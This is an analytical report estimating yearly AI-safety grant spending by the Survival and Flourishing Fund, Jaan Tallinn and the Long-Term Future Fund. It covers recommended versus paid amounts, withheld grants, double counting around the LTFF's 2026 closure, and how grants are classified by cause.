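Counting only MIRI's listed pledge raises the lower end of the 2025 range from $25.2 million to $26.6 million. The actual total is probably above $30 million, because an established organisation can often use grants it would have received anyway to claim a match. The same fact weakens the case that the pledges attracted new money to the field.

The matching pledges in the 2026 round may be harder to claim. SFF doesn't match donations that come directly or indirectly from a Funder in the same round, and Dustin Moskovitz is now one of the Funders. If SFF applies the rule as written, grants from Coefficient Giving might not qualify for matching.

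### Later changes to the tables

SFF's 2024 and 2025 tables both come with a warning that Tallinn may not complete every grant. In both years SFF also said it might add recommendations once it had more details. In 2025 it also warned that a grant's purpose or receiving charity could change. Matching Pledges carry a further risk because they aren't legally binding and SFF may find problems when it checks the recipient or its donations.

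The rows in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 table add up to $19.01 million, the full amount recommended, although SFF describes the table as containing "most" of the final recommendations. Missing recommendations therefore look like a smaller problem for that year than cancelled ones, which SFF doesn't mark in the table.

### Why "further opportunities" are not spending

SFF produced its 2024 and 2025 lists of further opportunities for other donors by rerunning the S-Process with hypothetical extra money. SFF's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2024 S-Process Round* (2024) gives results for an extra $5 million and an extra $10 million. For 2025, SFF used an extra $5 million and an extra $15 million.

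The two columns in each list are alternatives, since the larger budget includes the smaller one. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), which tests what AI systems can do, has $220,000 in the first 2025 column and $1,210,000 in the second. SFF was therefore suggesting at most $1,210,000 for METR, not the two columns' sum of $1,430,000.

The 2025 columns total $4.85 million and $14.22 million, so adding both to the main table would inflate that year's recommendations by $19.07 million, or more than half. Some recipients on the list, such as the International Association for Safe and Ethical Artificial Intelligence, have no row in the main table. If another donor followed one of these suggestions, the grant would belong in that donor's total.

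### Checking SFF's figures against Tallinn's

Tallinn's own yearly totals provide a check from the payer's side. In *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge*, Tallinn (2020) committed to giving at least the value of 20,000 ether, a cryptocurrency, each year from 2020 to 2024, calculated at that year's lowest price. He then reported what he had given each year.

*Jaan Tallinn's 2020 Philanthropy Overview* (Tallinn, 2021) reports a total of $4.3 million for 2020, mostly through SFF's rounds. The total rose to $22 million in 2021, according to *Jaan Tallinn's 2021 Philanthropy Overview* (Tallinn, 2022). *Jaan Tallinn's 2023 Philanthropy Overview* (Tallinn, 2024) gives a headline figure of $44 million for 2023, or $43.2 million without software and administration. The 2024 figure was $51 million, plus $2.0 million for software and administration.

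The next table compares these totals with SFF's records, in millions of dollars. The SFF column includes Lightspeed Grants and the Initiative Committee, as well as money from Funders other than Tallinn.

| Year | Tallinn's total, without overhead where he separates it | SFF's records |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 4.3 | 5.45 |
| 2021 | 22 | 19.37 |
| 2023 | 43.2 | 42.29 |
| 2024 | 51 | 40.57 |

Tallinn counts what he calls "endpoint grants", apparently meaning money for organisations that will use it themselves. His 2021 total still includes $1.9 million for organisations that regrant money, among them the LTFF, and he noted that some of it probably didn't belong in the total. SFF's 2021 tables list $2.09 million from Tallinn for the LTFF alone, so the two records don't match grant for grant. Part of that money may have moved in a different year, or he may have classified it differently.

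Tallinn's totals also include gifts outside SFF and to causes other than AI. His 2021 total leaves out another large charitable project then under way, which he said he might report in a later year. The totals also do not strictly follow payment dates. In April 2025 he reported more than $4 million of grants for the first quarter, "not including 2024 grants that were slow to disburse", and he seems to have counted those late payments toward 2024.

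The comparison is most useful for 2023, when SFF's records total only $32.67 million without Lightspeed. Tallinn reported $43.2 million for that year, which almost certainly includes the Lightspeed money. For 2023 and 2024 together, he reported $94.2 million. SFF's records total $82.86 million for the same period, but at least $2.95 million of that came from the Future of Life Institute and Blake Borgeson. At least $14 million of Tallinn's giving therefore does not appear in SFF's records.

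These figures are consistent with Tallinn having paid most of what SFF recommended. They aren't enough to establish that he paid all of it, because his gifts outside SFF could offset several million dollars of recommended grants that were never paid.

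## The LTFF's payout reports

The LTFF made grants from donations it collected, so its reports reflect actual payments more closely than SFF's tables do. Its two longest reports give recommended and paid totals side by side. The grants are harder to date, because a report can cover a single grant round or sixteen months of decisions.

### Rounds and totals up to 2021

The fund made one grant in 2017, of $14,838 to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. In its next round, in July 2018, it gave about $917,000 to four organisations, with more than half going to MIRI. After that, the managers usually reported two or three times a year.

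| Report | Total, $ | Grantees | Complication |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2018 | 95,500 | 4 | |
| April 2019 | 875,150 | 21 | First announced as 923,150 |
| August 2019 | 415,697 | 13 | First announced as 439,197 |
| November 2019 | 466,000 | 15 | |
| April 2020 | 488,350 | 13 | |
| September 2020 | 394,200 | 12 | |
| November 2020 | 505,000 | 11 | An upper limit |
| May 2021 | 1,650,795 | 27 | Up to 220,000 expected back |
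| July 2021 | 982,469 | 18 | Includes 10,000 that the recipient never took |
| December 2021 | 2,081,577 | 34 | The page header has 2,123,577 |

These rounds total $1.01 million for 2018 (including the July round), $1.76 million for 2019, $1.39 million for 2020 and $4.71 million for 2021. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) reports spending of $1.4 million for all of 2020, which is consistent with the sum here.

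The 2021 sum is less certain because the LTFF might get some of the money back. The May total includes $200,000 for David Krueger's new AI safety lab at Cambridge, but SFF had agreed that the first $120,000 of anything it gave Krueger would go back to the LTFF. The managers also expected to recover up to $100,000 from Po-Shen Loh's project, an app to fight pandemics.

In *July 2021*, Bergal, Habryka and colleagues included in the total only $200,000 of the $572,000 they had listed for a forecasting tournament on existential risk, because another donor covered the other $372,000. They did not make the same correction for the $10,000 grant that Dan Hendrycks turned down, which was for running a competition for measuring happiness.

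*December 2021*, by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, reports 34 grantees, including two whose grants it leaves out at their request. A private funder paid for two of the 32 listed grants, worth $110,000 together, on the managers' recommendation, so the dollar total may include money that the LTFF never paid. If all these deductions apply in full, the 2021 sum falls from $4.71 million to about $4.37 million.

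### Why some recommended grants went unpaid

In the early rounds, CEA, then the Long-Term Future Fund's parent charity, could turn down grants that the fund's managers recommended. The fund first announced $923,150 in grants for April 2019, subject to CEA's checks. Its payout report *April 2019* (2019) gives a total $48,000 lower because CEA had not approved two of the grants.

One grant was $20,000 for Lauren Lee to work on preventing burnout among people in effective altruism. It didn't meet the legal requirements for grants to individuals, and CEA later rejected a revised version as outside the fund's usual scope. A private donor eventually funded Lee instead. The other grant was $28,000 to give copies of a novel, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, to winners of mathematics olympiads. CEA was still deciding on it when a private donor paid for the books. The $48,000 still counts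 in an estimate of spending across the whole field, but as private donations rather than LTFF money.

The gap between the amounts recommended and paid was wider in the next round. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019), the managers recommended two grants that the fund didn't end up paying, $150,000 for the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills, and $10,000 for a researcher who then chose a different project. Adding both to the final total gives at least $575,697 recommended, of which the fund paid at most 72%.

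Only two reports cover 2022 to early 2024. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) wrote the first, and Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024) wrote the second, *May 2023 to March 2024*.

| | January 2022 to April 2023 | May 2023 to March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Months covered | 16 | 11 |
| Recommended | $13.0 million | $6,290,550 |
| Paid | $12.16 million | $5,363,105 |
| Difference | $0.84 million | $927,445 |
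| Share paid | 94% | 85% |
| Grants paid | 327 | 141 |

Unpaid and referred grants probably explain most of the $0.84 million difference. Bergal and colleagues marked three grants as approved but not yet paid: $220,000 for the alignment researcher Alexander Turner, $98,000 for Jeffrey Ladish to start an organisation called Palisade Research, and $10,840 for a workshop on AI consciousness. The managers also referred two grants, worth $501,000, to other funders. The five grants total $829,840, which is close enough to the difference to suggest that the recommended total includes the referrals. However, the managers rounded the $13.0 million, so the match could be partly luck.

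The later report has no comparable breakdown. Zhang and colleagues accepted 159 applications and paid 141, which leaves 18 unpaid grants averaging about $51,500. They referred at least two grants elsewhere but did not report the amounts. Some of the 18 may have been waiting for payment, and some applicants may have found other funding.

Delays could have contributed, since long waits give applicants good reason to look for money elsewhere. In mid-2023 the fund was short of cash, and the managers put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that were good enough to fund. One person who had applied in late April commented under Bergal and colleagues' report that they had received no reply to two emails over four months.

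The paid totals are the better measure of the LTFF's own spending. A pending grant can appear again in a later report, as Ladish's did when Zhang and colleagues listed $98,000 for Palisade Research under July 2023. Adding up the individual grants in both reports, including the longer write-ups, counts that money twice.

The individual amounts aren't always reliable either. In the 2022–23 report, the write-up lists $71,000 for Solomon Sia's work on the regulation of prediction markets, but the table lists $138,000. The report also gives two amounts, $54,543 and $72,000, for a retreat for winners of an AI alignment contest. The table's heading is "Awarded Amount", so some of its figures may be awards that changed before payment.

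### Dividing the reports into calendar years

The simplest way to get calendar years is to assume that the fund paid the same amount every month:

- January to April 2023: $12.16 million ÷ 16 × 4 = $3.04 million
- May to December 2023: $5.36 million ÷ 11 × 8 = $3.90 million

That makes $6.94 million for 2023. The same method gives $9.12 million for 2022 and $1.46 million for the first three months of 2024.

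Tables in both reports give the month of each decision, so the assumption of even spreading can be tested. The 2022–23 table lists 261 grants worth $10.03 million. Of that, $2.46 million (24.5%) dates from 2023, nearly the 25% that even spreading would give.

The assumption that the money was spread evenly fails for the next period. The table from Zhang and colleagues lists 122 grants worth $4.63 million. An even spread would put 73% of that in May to December 2023, but grants dated to those months total only $2.40 million, or 52%.

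Applying the dated shares to the paid totals gives $2.98 million for the first four months of 2023 and $2.78 million for the other eight, or $5.77 million for the year. Spreading the totals evenly therefore overstates 2023 by about $1.2 million, or 20%. The next table compares the two methods, in millions of dollars.

| Period | Spread evenly | Spread by decision date |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 9.12 | 9.18 |
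| 2023 | 6.94 | 5.77 |
| Early 2024 | 1.46 | 2.58 |

The error comes from the fund's cash shortage. The managers raised their standard for funding several times, and it peaked around September 2023. Open Philanthropy was at the time matching small donors' gifts two to one, up to $3.5 million, and donors used up the whole match. As the money came in, the managers lowered the standard. The dated grants average $0.30 million a month from May to December 2023, but those from March 2024 total $1.12 million.

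Zhang and colleagues said they covered grantmaking up to 31 March 2024, but their table includes eleven grants from April, totaling $0.50 million. The last row of the comparison is therefore labeled "early 2024" rather than "January to March".

The $5.77 million estimate is also uncertain, because it assumes that grants without a public date followed the same pattern as the rest. If none of them fell in 2023, the year's total would be about $4.9 million, and if all of them did, it would be about $7.8 million. The total for May to December is less uncertain. Even if every undated grant from the later report fell in 2023, that total would be only about $3.25 million, well below the $3.90 million from even spreading.

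Decision dates also differ from payment dates. Bergal and colleagues said the fund spent about $1 million a month from March to May 2023, whereas the public grants dated to those months average $0.65 million. Withheld grants would account for some of the difference, and payments on earlier decisions probably account for more. Six grants that appear only in the later report's write-ups have no date in the table, and at least one of them started in September 2023. These gaps suggest a 2023 figure slightly above $5.77 million, so $6 million is a reasonable round number.

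### Withheld and anonymised grants

Some grantees asked the LTFF to leave their grants out of its public reports, while others asked it only to remove their names. In the 2022–23 report, the managers left out grants to 52 grantees, worth $1.41 million. In the next report, they left out 13, worth $529,819, and anonymised 25, worth $790,251.

The paid totals almost certainly include all of these. For May 2023 to March 2024, the fund paid 141 grants, which equals the 122 in the table plus six that appear only in the write-ups and 13 withheld. The 25 anonymised grants are already among the public ones, so adding their $790,251 to the paid total would count them twice.

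The dollar amounts match less closely. The same 141 grants add up to $5.48 million, about 2% more than the fund paid. The gap is larger for the anonymised grants, which are listed at a total of $1.01 million, while Zhang and colleagues said those grantees had received $790,251. Perhaps the fund was paying one or two of the larger grants in instalments.

The evidence for 2022–23 is less exact but supports the same conclusion. The paid total is $2.13 million higher than the public table's total, which is more than enough to account for the $1.41 million of withheld grants. The 261 public grants and 52 withheld ones add up to 313, so about 14 of the 327 paid grants seem to be missing from the table for some other reason.

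The table also has 69 rows under the name "Anonymous", totalling $2.06 million. These can't be the 52 withheld grants, because neither the number nor the amount matches. The fund was probably already separating withheld grants from anonymised ones, although Bergal and colleagues gave a figure only for the withheld ones.

An estimate based on the paid totals therefore does not need to be adjusted for grants that were not made public, but adding up only the public grants will miss at least $1.94 million over the 27 months, or 11% of what the fund paid.

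The Long-Term Future Fund's managers began offering applicants privacy while they were still writing detailed public reports. In May 2021 the fund told applicants that it could make anonymous grants or refer them to private donors who didn't need to report publicly. By the July 2021 report, public reporting had become optional.

In the comments under the 2022–23 report, one fund manager wrote that most people who asked for privacy didn't want their connection to effective altruism to become widely known, and that only a small minority were working on information that could be dangerous to publish. A commenter thought many were individuals who didn't want their income to show up in a Google search. The amounts for 2022–23 fit the commenter's explanation, since the average withheld grant was about $27,000, compared with $37,000 for all grants. In the following period, the average withheld grant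 was about $41,000, slightly more than the overall average of $38,000.

Another commenter accepted privacy for small grants and junior researchers but wanted more openness about grants of around $200,000 per person per year. The manager suggested letting donors restrict their gifts to public grants. A drawback is that if 10% of the money went to private grants and donors restricted 80% of their gifts, half of the unrestricted money would have to go to private grants.

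Linchuan Zhang, the main author of the 2023–24 report, had also become somewhat less keen on anonymous grants. Zhang suspected that some grantees asked for anonymity only because disclosing their funding source can be a nuisance. Zhang wrote that this is understandable for each person but leaves everyone else less well informed. At least one other manager disagreed.

### Longer gaps and shorter explanations

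The early reports explained grants at great length, largely because of Oliver Habryka, a fund manager who also worked on LessWrong. In the April 2019 report, Habryka argued that funders in effective altruism rarely tell applicants what they think of them. He therefore gave his real reasons for each grant, along with his doubts, so that readers could predict his later decisions.

The resulting reports were unusually frank. Habryka recommended $30,000 for Turner even though he doubted that Turner's line of research would make much progress on the core problems of AI alignment. He wanted to support the way Turner worked, and he relied on the judgment of other researchers who thought more highly of the research itself. In August 2019 he warned readers of the Long-Term Future Fund's report that his criticisms, taken together, would give them the wrong impression, since he thought highly of the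 round as a whole.

Explanations like these took a lot of work. Habryka and his colleague Ben Pace discussed the August grants at length, split the drafting, and revised the drafts until they matched Habryka's views. A third person edited them.

The managers couldn't keep this up. In his report on the November 2019 grants, *Long-Term Future Fund*, Habryka (2020) gave only short explanations because restructuring, fundraising and discussions about the fund's scope had taken up the managers' time. He planned to publish longer ones within weeks. In the next round's report, he said the pandemic had disrupted that plan and that he was cutting back his work for the fund because he had become less excited about what it could add.

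The Long-Term Future Fund's *September 2020* (2020) announced two new managers, Adam Gleave and Asya Bergal, who would increase the fund's capacity to evaluate grants carefully. In November 2020 the fund received three times as many applications as in the previous round.

Detailed explanations returned for a while. In May 2021 Gleave estimated what the fund got for its money when it topped up a PhD student's income. He expected $20,000 a year to produce two to eight extra hours of useful work a week, at roughly $50 to $200 an hour. He said he would be very happy to pay $50 for an hour of a typical junior AI safety researcher's time, but would lean against paying $200.

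By July 2021 the fund had replaced its rounds with rolling applications, so it no longer had a natural time to publish a report. Bergal and colleagues described their July report as "substantially delayed". The next report took even longer. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues (2022) did not publish the grants from the second half of 2021 until 18 August 2022, in *Long-Term Future Fund*, the forum version of the December 2021 report. They explained that the fund was making more grants and the managers had limited time, so most grants would be described in one sentence from then on.

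Applications to the fund rose from an average of 35 a month in late 2021 to 69 a month in 2022 and 90 a month in early 2023. Bergal and colleagues wrote longer explanations for 15 of the 327 grants in their report, and Zhang and colleagues did so for seven of 141.

There is a good case for this trade. Many LTFF grants were for a few thousand dollars, and writing a page of reasoning about each would have taken time away from judging other applicants. The managers also began to explain their decisions in other ways, publishing posts about the kinds of projects they would fund with a little more money and about hypothetical projects they would narrowly reject. These posts may be more useful to prospective donors than old grant reports. The 2023–24 report also notes what happened afterwards for three of its seven highlighted grants, which is harder to do when a report appears soon after the decisions.

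Readers lost some useful detail when the longer explanations became rare. One reader who mainly supported work on present-day problems commented that the longer explanations made AI safety funding feel less like a black box. The few that remain can't stand in for the rest, since Zhang and colleagues warned that the grants they highlighted were unlikely to be typical. Long gaps between reports also mean that anyone compiling a yearly total may have to wait many months for the figures, or guess.

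The table lists a name, an amount and a month for each grant, which is more useful for a spending estimate than prose, but it doesn't show whether the fund had paid. In the 2022–23 report, the notes about the three unpaid grants appear only in the longer write-ups. Two of those grants, Turner's and the consciousness workshop, are also in the table, where they look the same as paid grants.

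## The LTFF's grants database and its closure in 2026

The LTFF's last payout report stops at March 2024, more than two years before the fund closed. Anyone totaling later grants has to rely on EA Funds' public database, which covers all its funds, and on a single lifetime figure that EA Funds published when the LTFF closed.

### What the database lists

In its announcement, EA Funds described the database as a list of all its public grants, with the fund that made each one, a project summary, the grantee and the "payout amount". Each row also gives the grant's round as a calendar quarter, such as 2023 Q3. Users can filter the list by fund, date, grantee and size, or download it all as a spreadsheet. One row for 2023 Q3 lists $121,575 for Robert Miles to spend a year making videos and podcasts about AI safety and building a community for newcomers.

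The database lists each grant in full under one quarter, however long the work lasts. Miles's funding therefore counts entirely towards 2023, even if much of the work took place in 2024. The same quarter includes a retroactive grant of $29,760 to Thomas Kwa for research on what goes wrong when people optimise an imperfect measure. Adding up the rows for a period gives the total the fund granted, which can differ a lot from how much work its money supported during that time.

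EA Funds' *Grants Database* listed 1,591 grants from four funds in April 2026, so calculating a total for the LTFF requires filtering by fund first. One grant from the Global Health and Development Fund, $2.5 million for vitamin A supplements in Chad, is larger than all the dated public LTFF grants from May to December 2023 combined. A minor drawback is that the filter also removes AI safety grants that the EA Infrastructure Fund made, such as $16,627 for a machine-learning course in Oxford for AI safety researchers.

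The database includes anonymised grants, such as $115,000 for tuition on a master's course in computer science, but omits withheld grants. Withheld grants made up at least 11% of what the LTFF paid between January 2022 and March 2024, and EA Funds hasn't published a figure for the period since. If the share stayed at 11%, the LTFF would have paid about $1.12 million in total for every $1 million of public grants.

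### Whether the amounts are recommended or paid

EA Funds' announcement calls the amounts in the database payouts, but the database page introduces the list as grants "we have recommended". The LTFF's last two payout reports show that it had paid 94% and then 85% of what its managers recommended. If the database includes every recommended grant, adding up the rows would overstate payments by 6% at the first rate and 17% at the second.

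Most rows probably record grants that the fund paid, because EA Funds said it would generally add entries soon after paying. However, the database has no field for a payment date, and it doesn't show whether the fund paid in instalments or whether a grantee later returned some of the money, so "recommended" is a safer label than "paid" for a total based on the rows.

### How quickly entries appear

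EA Funds gave up regular written reports partly because they were slow. It hoped the database would stay much more up to date, but the database has probably fallen short. In April 2026 it still covered only 2017 to 2025. Its entries were probably at least a few months behind, since at least one of the four funds likely made a public grant in the first three months of 2026. The last quarters of 2025 may also have been incomplete.

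People who use the data must decide how to handle a partial year. Rubens (2025), in *Historical EA funding data*, estimated how complete each funder's 2025 data was and scaled it up. For example, Rubens doubled the first-half figures for grants from the charity evaluator GiveWell.

Doubling the first-half total would give a poor estimate of the LTFF's 2025 grants, because the parent charity stopped processing new grants in June and July. For example, if the fund would normally have paid $300,000 a month and the database dates grants by payment, the first half would contain five months of grants, or $1.5 million, and doubling that would give $3.0 million. If the fund paid the delayed grants later that year, the true total would be $3.6 million.

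*EA Grants Database* (Foerster, 2026), an independent website with almost the same name, gathers the published grants of several funders. Foerster updates it by running a script. The site is convenient for searching across funders, but it relies entirely on what they publish, so it can't fill gaps in EA Funds' own list.

### Testing the lifetime total

The two long payout reports cover only 27 months but account for $17.52 million, about half of the LTFF's lifetime total of just under $35 million, and for 468 of its more than 820 grants. The rounds from 2017 to 2021 account for another $8.89 million and about 173 grants.

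Subtracting all of this leaves roughly $8.6 million and 180 grants for the period after the last report, an average of about $48,000 per grant, compared with $41,000 before. The lifetime figure is therefore consistent with the earlier reports and gives a rough estimate for the years without reports.

The estimate depends on what EA Funds added up, which it didn't explain. If the $35 million leaves out withheld grants, for instance, the withheld grants in the earlier reports shouldn't be subtracted from it. The next table shows how the result varies by method, in millions of dollars. The last column divides the remainder by the 27 months from May 2024 to July 2026, since the last report's table already includes some grants from April 2024.

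| What the $35 million may count | Total up to the last report | Remainder | Remainder per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid amounts, with withheld grants | 26.4 | 8.6 | 3.8 |
| Paid amounts, without withheld grants | 24.5 | 10.5 | 4.7 |
| Recommended amounts, with withheld grants | 28.2 | 6.8 | 3.0 |
| Recommended amounts, without withheld grants | 26.2 | 8.8 | 3.9 |

The first and last rows are close because the two corrections nearly cancel out. The last row is what we would expect if EA Funds simply added up its public database and the database lists recommended amounts. Any grants the fund has withheld since March 2024 would add to the figures in the rows that exclude withheld grants.

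Spreading the central figure of $8.6 million evenly gives about $5.1 million for 2024 (including the early 2024 grants in the last report), $3.8 million for 2025, and $2.2 million for 2026 up to the closure. These are placeholders, since the same method overstated 2023 by about 20% and could easily be that far off here. Adding up the database's quarterly rows, with an allowance for withheld grants, would give better estimates for 2024 and 2025 if the entries for those years are complete.

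Even a rough estimate shows a large decline from the $9.2 million of 2022. A lack of donations explains part of the fall in 2023, but probably not the low figure for the last year or two. The LTFF still had about $3.7 million when it closed, enough for roughly another year of grants at its recent pace.

### Why the managers closed the fund

Caleb Parikh, who led the LTFF, explained the decision to close it in EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. The EA Forum's *Transformative AI Fund* (2026), an index page on an effective altruism discussion site, dates the post to 11 August 2026. EA Funds announced the successor, the Transformative AI Fund, in a separate post at the same time.

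Parikh gave the reasons as a personal view and warned that the other managers might disagree with parts of it. One reason was that the LTFF had become less unusual. In 2017 few other funders made AI safety grants, but by 2026 several ran large programmes for technical research, policy work and people changing careers. Another was that the managers had other projects they thought would do more good. Oliver Habryka, for example, had just started Lightcone Commons, a platform where several funders choose and pay for grants together.

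Another reason was friction with CEA, the LTFF's parent charity. Most of the fund's grants were easy for CEA to handle, but many of the ones that excited Parikh most were not. These included grants to individuals, for-profit companies and projects close to political advocacy, which took disproportionate time and created legal or reputational risks. Over time, Parikh had begun to limit the fund to considering grants that CEA could manage. Parikh thought CEA's caution was reasonable and described the disagreement as a matter of preference. The caution may have lowered the LTFF's later totals a little without showing up as rejections, because the managers never considered some grants, but Parikh gave no numbers.

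Parikh also doubted that full-time grantmakers are the best people to decide how to spend the billions of dollars that AI company employees may soon give away. In Parikh's view, the main shortage is of people who can notice important ideas that others have overlooked, not of time to evaluate applications. Full-time grantmakers spend little time doing research or building organisations, so they find it hard to form deep views of their own. The LTFF had therefore relied mostly on part-time grantmakers who also did such work.

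The successor fund takes the opposite approach and relies on full-time staff. Lowe Lundin heads it full-time, and it was hiring a second full-time grantmaker at its launch. EA Funds hopes to repeat the recent growth of its Animal Welfare Fund, which it attributes mainly to a full-time leader who hired a strong team. It also sees a shortage of new organisations that could use the expected money.

The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Parikh accepted that dedicated staff are very useful for processing small grants, and most of the LTFF's grants were small. There is little evidence for either approach, since one side relies on a single fund's success and the other on one manager's experience.

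EA Funds could have given the new team the LTFF name, but Parikh argued against it. He said the LTFF's record mostly reflected the judgment of particular people, and that the new team should build its own record. In 2025, he and colleagues had already said that EA Funds would consider renaming a fund after a major change of staff, and they thought the LTFF was the most likely case.

### What happens to the remaining $3.7 million

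EA Funds planned to divide the LTFF's balance into two parts:

- **About $2.8 million** for existing LTFF applications and other projects meant to improve the long-term future. The LTFF's managers would make the final decisions, mostly through the first round of Lightcone Commons.
- **About $0.9 million** for the Transformative AI Fund, as a seed grant so that it could start before raising money of its own.

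The $0.9 million is a transfer between two funds at the same charity. Researchers and organisations receive none of it until the new fund makes grants. If the new fund divides the money among 20 projects, the correct total for the field is $0.9 million, but adding the seed grant to the 20 later grants counts the money twice and gives $1.8 million.

The LTFF planned to pay the seed grant through CEA's usual grantmaking process, so it could get a row in the grants database. The new fund has said that its own public grants will go into the same database. Anyone adding up both funds' rows would then count the money twice. The "~$1M" seed grant in the new fund's launch post is also almost certainly the same money as the $0.9 million, so adding those two figures would be double counting too.

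If the LTFF granted about $2.2 million before the closure and distributes the other $2.8 million by the end of 2026, its grants to projects for the year will total $5.0 million. The new fund could add at most $0.9 million from its seed grant, for a total of $5.9 million. Including the seed grant itself would count that money twice and raise the total to $6.8 million. If the new fund hasn't spent the seed grant by December, the double count will instead affect the combined total for 2026 and 2027.

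Even a correct total would make 2026 look unusual. The LTFF's giving would be $5.0 million, about a third more than the estimate for 2025, even though the fund was closing. The increase would come from savings that donors had built up earlier, and giving would fall close to zero the following year.

The closure post also leaves some doubt about which fund's name the final grants will appear under, because it describes the plan in two ways. In one version, the LTFF will spend down the money. In the other, it will transfer the whole balance to the new fund, whose name is left as a placeholder, but the LTFF's managers will still control "up to three-quarters" of the money. If EA Funds follows the second version in its accounts, the database could list the LTFF's last grants under the Transformative AI Fund. Either way, the $2.8 million is not part of the $35 million lifetime total, which counts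 only grants made before the closure.

The final sum may also exceed $3.7 million. EA Funds' *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed* says that the fund no longer accepts donations, but some were still due to arrive indirectly. Giving What We Can, a charity that advises donors, runs a fund that passes money on to other funds. Its *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) says that donations this fund received before October 2026 would still go to the LTFF and to the Emerging Challenges Fund of Longview Philanthropy, another adviser to donors. Both of those funds planned a final round for late 2026, so the year's total for small AI safety funders may include two sets of one-off grants.

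Caleb and colleagues promised in 2025 that each fund's donations would pay only for its own grants, and it is less clear how the seed grant fits with that promise. Parikh presented the seed grant as faithful to what LTFF donors wanted but did not mention the promise. Treating the transfer as an ordinary LTFF grant may formally satisfy the promise, but a donor who read the 2025 post could reasonably have expected something else.

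### Reporting by the Transformative AI Fund

A table of yearly spending should distinguish the new fund from the LTFF, because the new fund supports work on pandemics and nuclear weapons only where they overlap with AI, while the LTFF's remit covered threats to the long-term future in general. The new fund's grants will be similar in size to the LTFF's. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* gives a typical range of $10,000 to $150,000, with few grants above $300,000.

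EA Funds has promised fuller reporting than the LTFF provided in its last two years. The new fund will list public grants in the database and publish reports, quarterly at first, that give totals by cause area and grant size and assess impact. The reports will also explain a representative selection of grants, unlike the few highlighted in the LTFF's last report.

The new fund will leave withheld grants out of the database but include them in the totals in its reports. If it keeps this promise, readers can work out how much it withheld each quarter by subtracting the public grants from the reported total. Its rule for withholding grants also seems stricter than the LTFF's. The LTFF made public reporting optional for grantees, whereas the new fund will leave out a grant when it and the grantee conclude that the work should not be public.

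EA Funds said the fund's first report would come out before the end of 2026 and asked readers to judge the fund by its reports instead of its launch post. It appeared not to have published a report by early December. Giving What We Can has declined to rely on its old evaluation of the LTFF for the new fund, which has a different team, and EA Funds has agreed to a new evaluation in early 2027.

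## Separating AI grants from other grants

The yearly totals for both funds include grants for longevity research, pandemic prevention and other work outside AI safety. SFF's announcements list recipients without sorting them by cause, so anyone who wants a total for AI grants has to classify the recipients or use someone else's classification.

### García's classification of the 2025 round

Juan García separated AI grants from other grants in SFF's 2025 round in *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, published in September 2025. He looked briefly at the websites of the 89 organisations he counted in the round and assigned each one or two causes. He considered only their work from the previous two years, because many earlier grantees had recently moved into AI.

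For each cause, García calculated a minimum and a maximum. The minimum includes only organisations he was confident worked mainly or entirely on that cause. The maximum adds the full amount for every organisation that had that cause as one of its two causes. His best guess is the average of the minimum and the maximum.

| Cause | Minimum, $ million | Maximum, $ million | Average, $ million | Share of total |
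|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 28.17 | 30.62 | 29.40 | 86% |
| Biosecurity | 2.25 | 2.88 | 2.57 | 7% |
| Other global catastrophic risks | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.5% |
| Various | 1.32 | 2.89 | 2.11 | 6% |
| **Total** | | | **34.23** | |

Taking the average counts half of a two-cause organisation's money toward each cause. For example, a $100,000 grant to a group that works on AI and biosecurity adds nothing to either cause's minimum and $100,000 to each maximum, so each average rises by $50,000.

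The AI minimum and maximum differ by $2,456,950. The differences for the other three causes add up to exactly the same amount, so every organisation with two causes must have had AI as one of them. The AI share only ranges from 82%, if none of this money is counted as AI, to 89%, if all of it is.

García said he was no authority on most of the organisations, but would be extremely surprised if corrections moved any cause by more than a few percent. That seems right, although the range doesn't cover mistakes about organisations he assigned to a single cause. Lightcone Infrastructure ($1,311,000), the technology policy group Foundation for American Innovation ($777,000) and the forecasting platform Metaculus ($750,000) all do some work outside AI. Together they received more than $2,456,950, so García must have assigned at least one of them to a single cause. Counting half of the money for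 Lightcone and the Foundation as non-AI spending would lower the AI figure by about $1 million, or three percentage points.

His total is also $103,000 lower than the sum of the rows in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's table. That is exactly the amount recommended for Forethought Research, so he may have left out that row by accident. The difference is too small to matter for a yearly estimate.

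### Recipients that are hard to classify

The following recipients show where the boundary gets difficult.

| Recipient | Round | Recommended, $ | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureDNA | 2025 | 1,500,000 | Screening orders for synthetic DNA |
| Metaculus | 2025 | 750,000 | Forecasting |
| Ovelle Bio | 2025 | 667,000 | Fertility |
| Vitalism Charity Project | 2025 | 220,000 | Longevity |
| Charter Cities Institute | 2024 | 119,000 | New cities with their own rules |

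The SecureDNA grant matters most of these because of its size. SecureDNA's screening is meant to stop people from ordering the genetic material of dangerous pathogens. AI could make such pathogens easier to design, so someone who counts work on both AI and biosecurity as AI spending might include part of this grant. García seems to have counted all of it as biosecurity, since the grants to SecureDNA and its sister project SecureBio add up to exactly his minimum for that cause. Counting the whole SecureDNA grant as AI instead would raise the AI share from 86% to 90%.

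García probably counted Metaculus as partly AI. He mentioned fertility and forecasting among the "various" causes, but Ovelle Bio and Metaculus together received $1.42 million, more than the $1.32 million minimum for that category, so they can't both be in the minimum. If he assigned Metaculus two causes, half of its money, $375,000, is in the AI figure.

Ovelle Bio and the Vitalism Charity Project are easier to leave out. If grants counted as AI safety because healthier or more capable people would cope better with advanced AI, almost any grant for human welfare would qualify. The Vitalism row also understates what the project received, because its $340,000 Speculation Grant replaced the smaller recommendation. The amount outside AI was therefore $120,000 higher than García's method shows.

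A grant recommended by a track with an AI theme isn't necessarily an AI grant. All of the Charter Cities Institute's $119,000 came from the Freedom Track, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 table shows that at least two Recommenders publicly disowned the recommendation.

### What "general support" leaves out

SFF's tables have a purpose column, but it rarely helps with classification. The 2024 and 2025 tables list every grant as general support, either of a whole organisation or of a named project, so the recipient can spend the money on whatever that organisation or project does.

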